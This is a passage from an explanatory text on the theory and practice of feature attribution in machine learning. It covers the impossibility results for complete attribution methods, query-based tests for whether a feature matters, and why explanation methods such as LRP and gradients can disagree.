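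The image result is less relevant to shortcuts than it seems, because each test changed a single pixel slightly, while a user who suspects a tag wants to know what happens if the whole tag disappears. The theorem can cover groups of features, but only for changes that stop short of the baseline. When a feature is replaced with its baseline value, a complete and linear score gives the exact change in output if the model adds up separate functions. In models A, B and C, setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, as the score indicates. This guarantee also disappears when features interact, as min(1, a + b) showed for single features.

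### Does it apply to LRP and plain gradients?

Bilodeau and colleagues define attribution methods as depending only on the function, the baseline and the input. Their theorem doesn't cover LRP as a whole, because LRP's scores can also depend on how the network computes the function, and many versions aren't complete when the network has biases. Even so, when there is only one input, any LRP rule that conserves the output must assign all of it to that input. Such a rule gives A, B and C the same score of 1, so its scores don't distinguish a helpful increase from a harmful one.

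With biases in the denominators, the basic rule no longer conserves relevance and becomes gradient × input. Its scores for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, which have the right signs. In this example, requiring relevance scores to add up hides the local behaviour.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either, and the last column of the table distinguishes the first three models correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues state that one can always use the gradient to determine whether a feature matters if the changes are small enough. But in their proof, how small depends on the model. For any fixed distance, some differentiable function is flat at the input and rises just beyond it, so the gradient guarantees nothing at that distance without a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

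### Asking the model directly

The model's output at a changed input is available to anyone who can run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore propose changing the feature at random n times and checking whether the output moves. Suppose the feature can change by up to δ, an effect counts if it reaches ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of input. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it detects a real one with a probability of

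1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Without the limit L, the effect could be confined to an extremely narrow spike that queries could miss. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the effect, so five queries have about a 92% chance.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. Searching a whole photograph this way would be impractical without some idea of where to look.

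A heatmap can suggest which feature to test. In the horse example, LRP highlighted the corner, and a few edits showed whether the tag mattered. The highlighted region only has to be worth checking, so the scores don't need a precise reading, and an edit can expose the kind of false alarm found in the dog photographs. This approach fails if the heatmap never marks the shortcut or the user never looks at the right image. The edit also needs care, because a crude replacement can create an off-manifold input.

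### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Participants mostly defined disagreement as a difference in the most important features (21 people), a feature's sign (19) or the order of the top features (18). All but one thought the raw values weren't comparable across methods.

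Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. When they applied the measures to six methods, eight models and four data sets, they found that explanations often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

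Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. In the earlier linear example, f = 3a + b − 2c, sensitivity analysis ranks the features a, c, b, while the size of their contributions ranks them b, c, a. Feature agreement is therefore 0 for the top feature and 0.5 for the top two.

Signs can conflict for the same reason. Suppose a model gives past bankruptcies a weight of 2 in its denial score and measures them relative to the average applicant. For someone at −1, below the average, the derivative is 2 because more bankruptcies would make denial more likely, and the contribution is −2 because this applicant's record made denial less likely. The two values have opposite signs but are consistent with each other. One participant described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against.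 The participant called this a clear disagreement and would have trusted the prediction only under the first explanation.

Other disagreements do need an explanation. If two programs are supposed to compute LRP with the same rules but produce different heatmaps, at least one has a bug or an undocumented setting. When two methods meant to show whether a model relies on a tag disagree, removing the tag can show which is right. A user therefore needs to know what each score measures before treating a conflict as a warning about the model.

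Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence. Chaszczewicz reports an argument by Neely and others that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is already nearly ideal. All four methods in the 2022 study marked the hospital tag to some extent in models that ignored it, so a user who trusted their consensus would have been misled. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. This may reduce confusion for users, but the agreement then comes partly from the training, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

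Heatmaps can also disagree because the models differ. If two features are identical, two equally accurate networks can each rely on a different one, as with retraining in ROAR, and a faithful method must then rank the features differently for each network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. If an auditor retrains a model and a new feature ranks first, the new heatmap may therefore be correct, because the retrained model may rely on a different feature.
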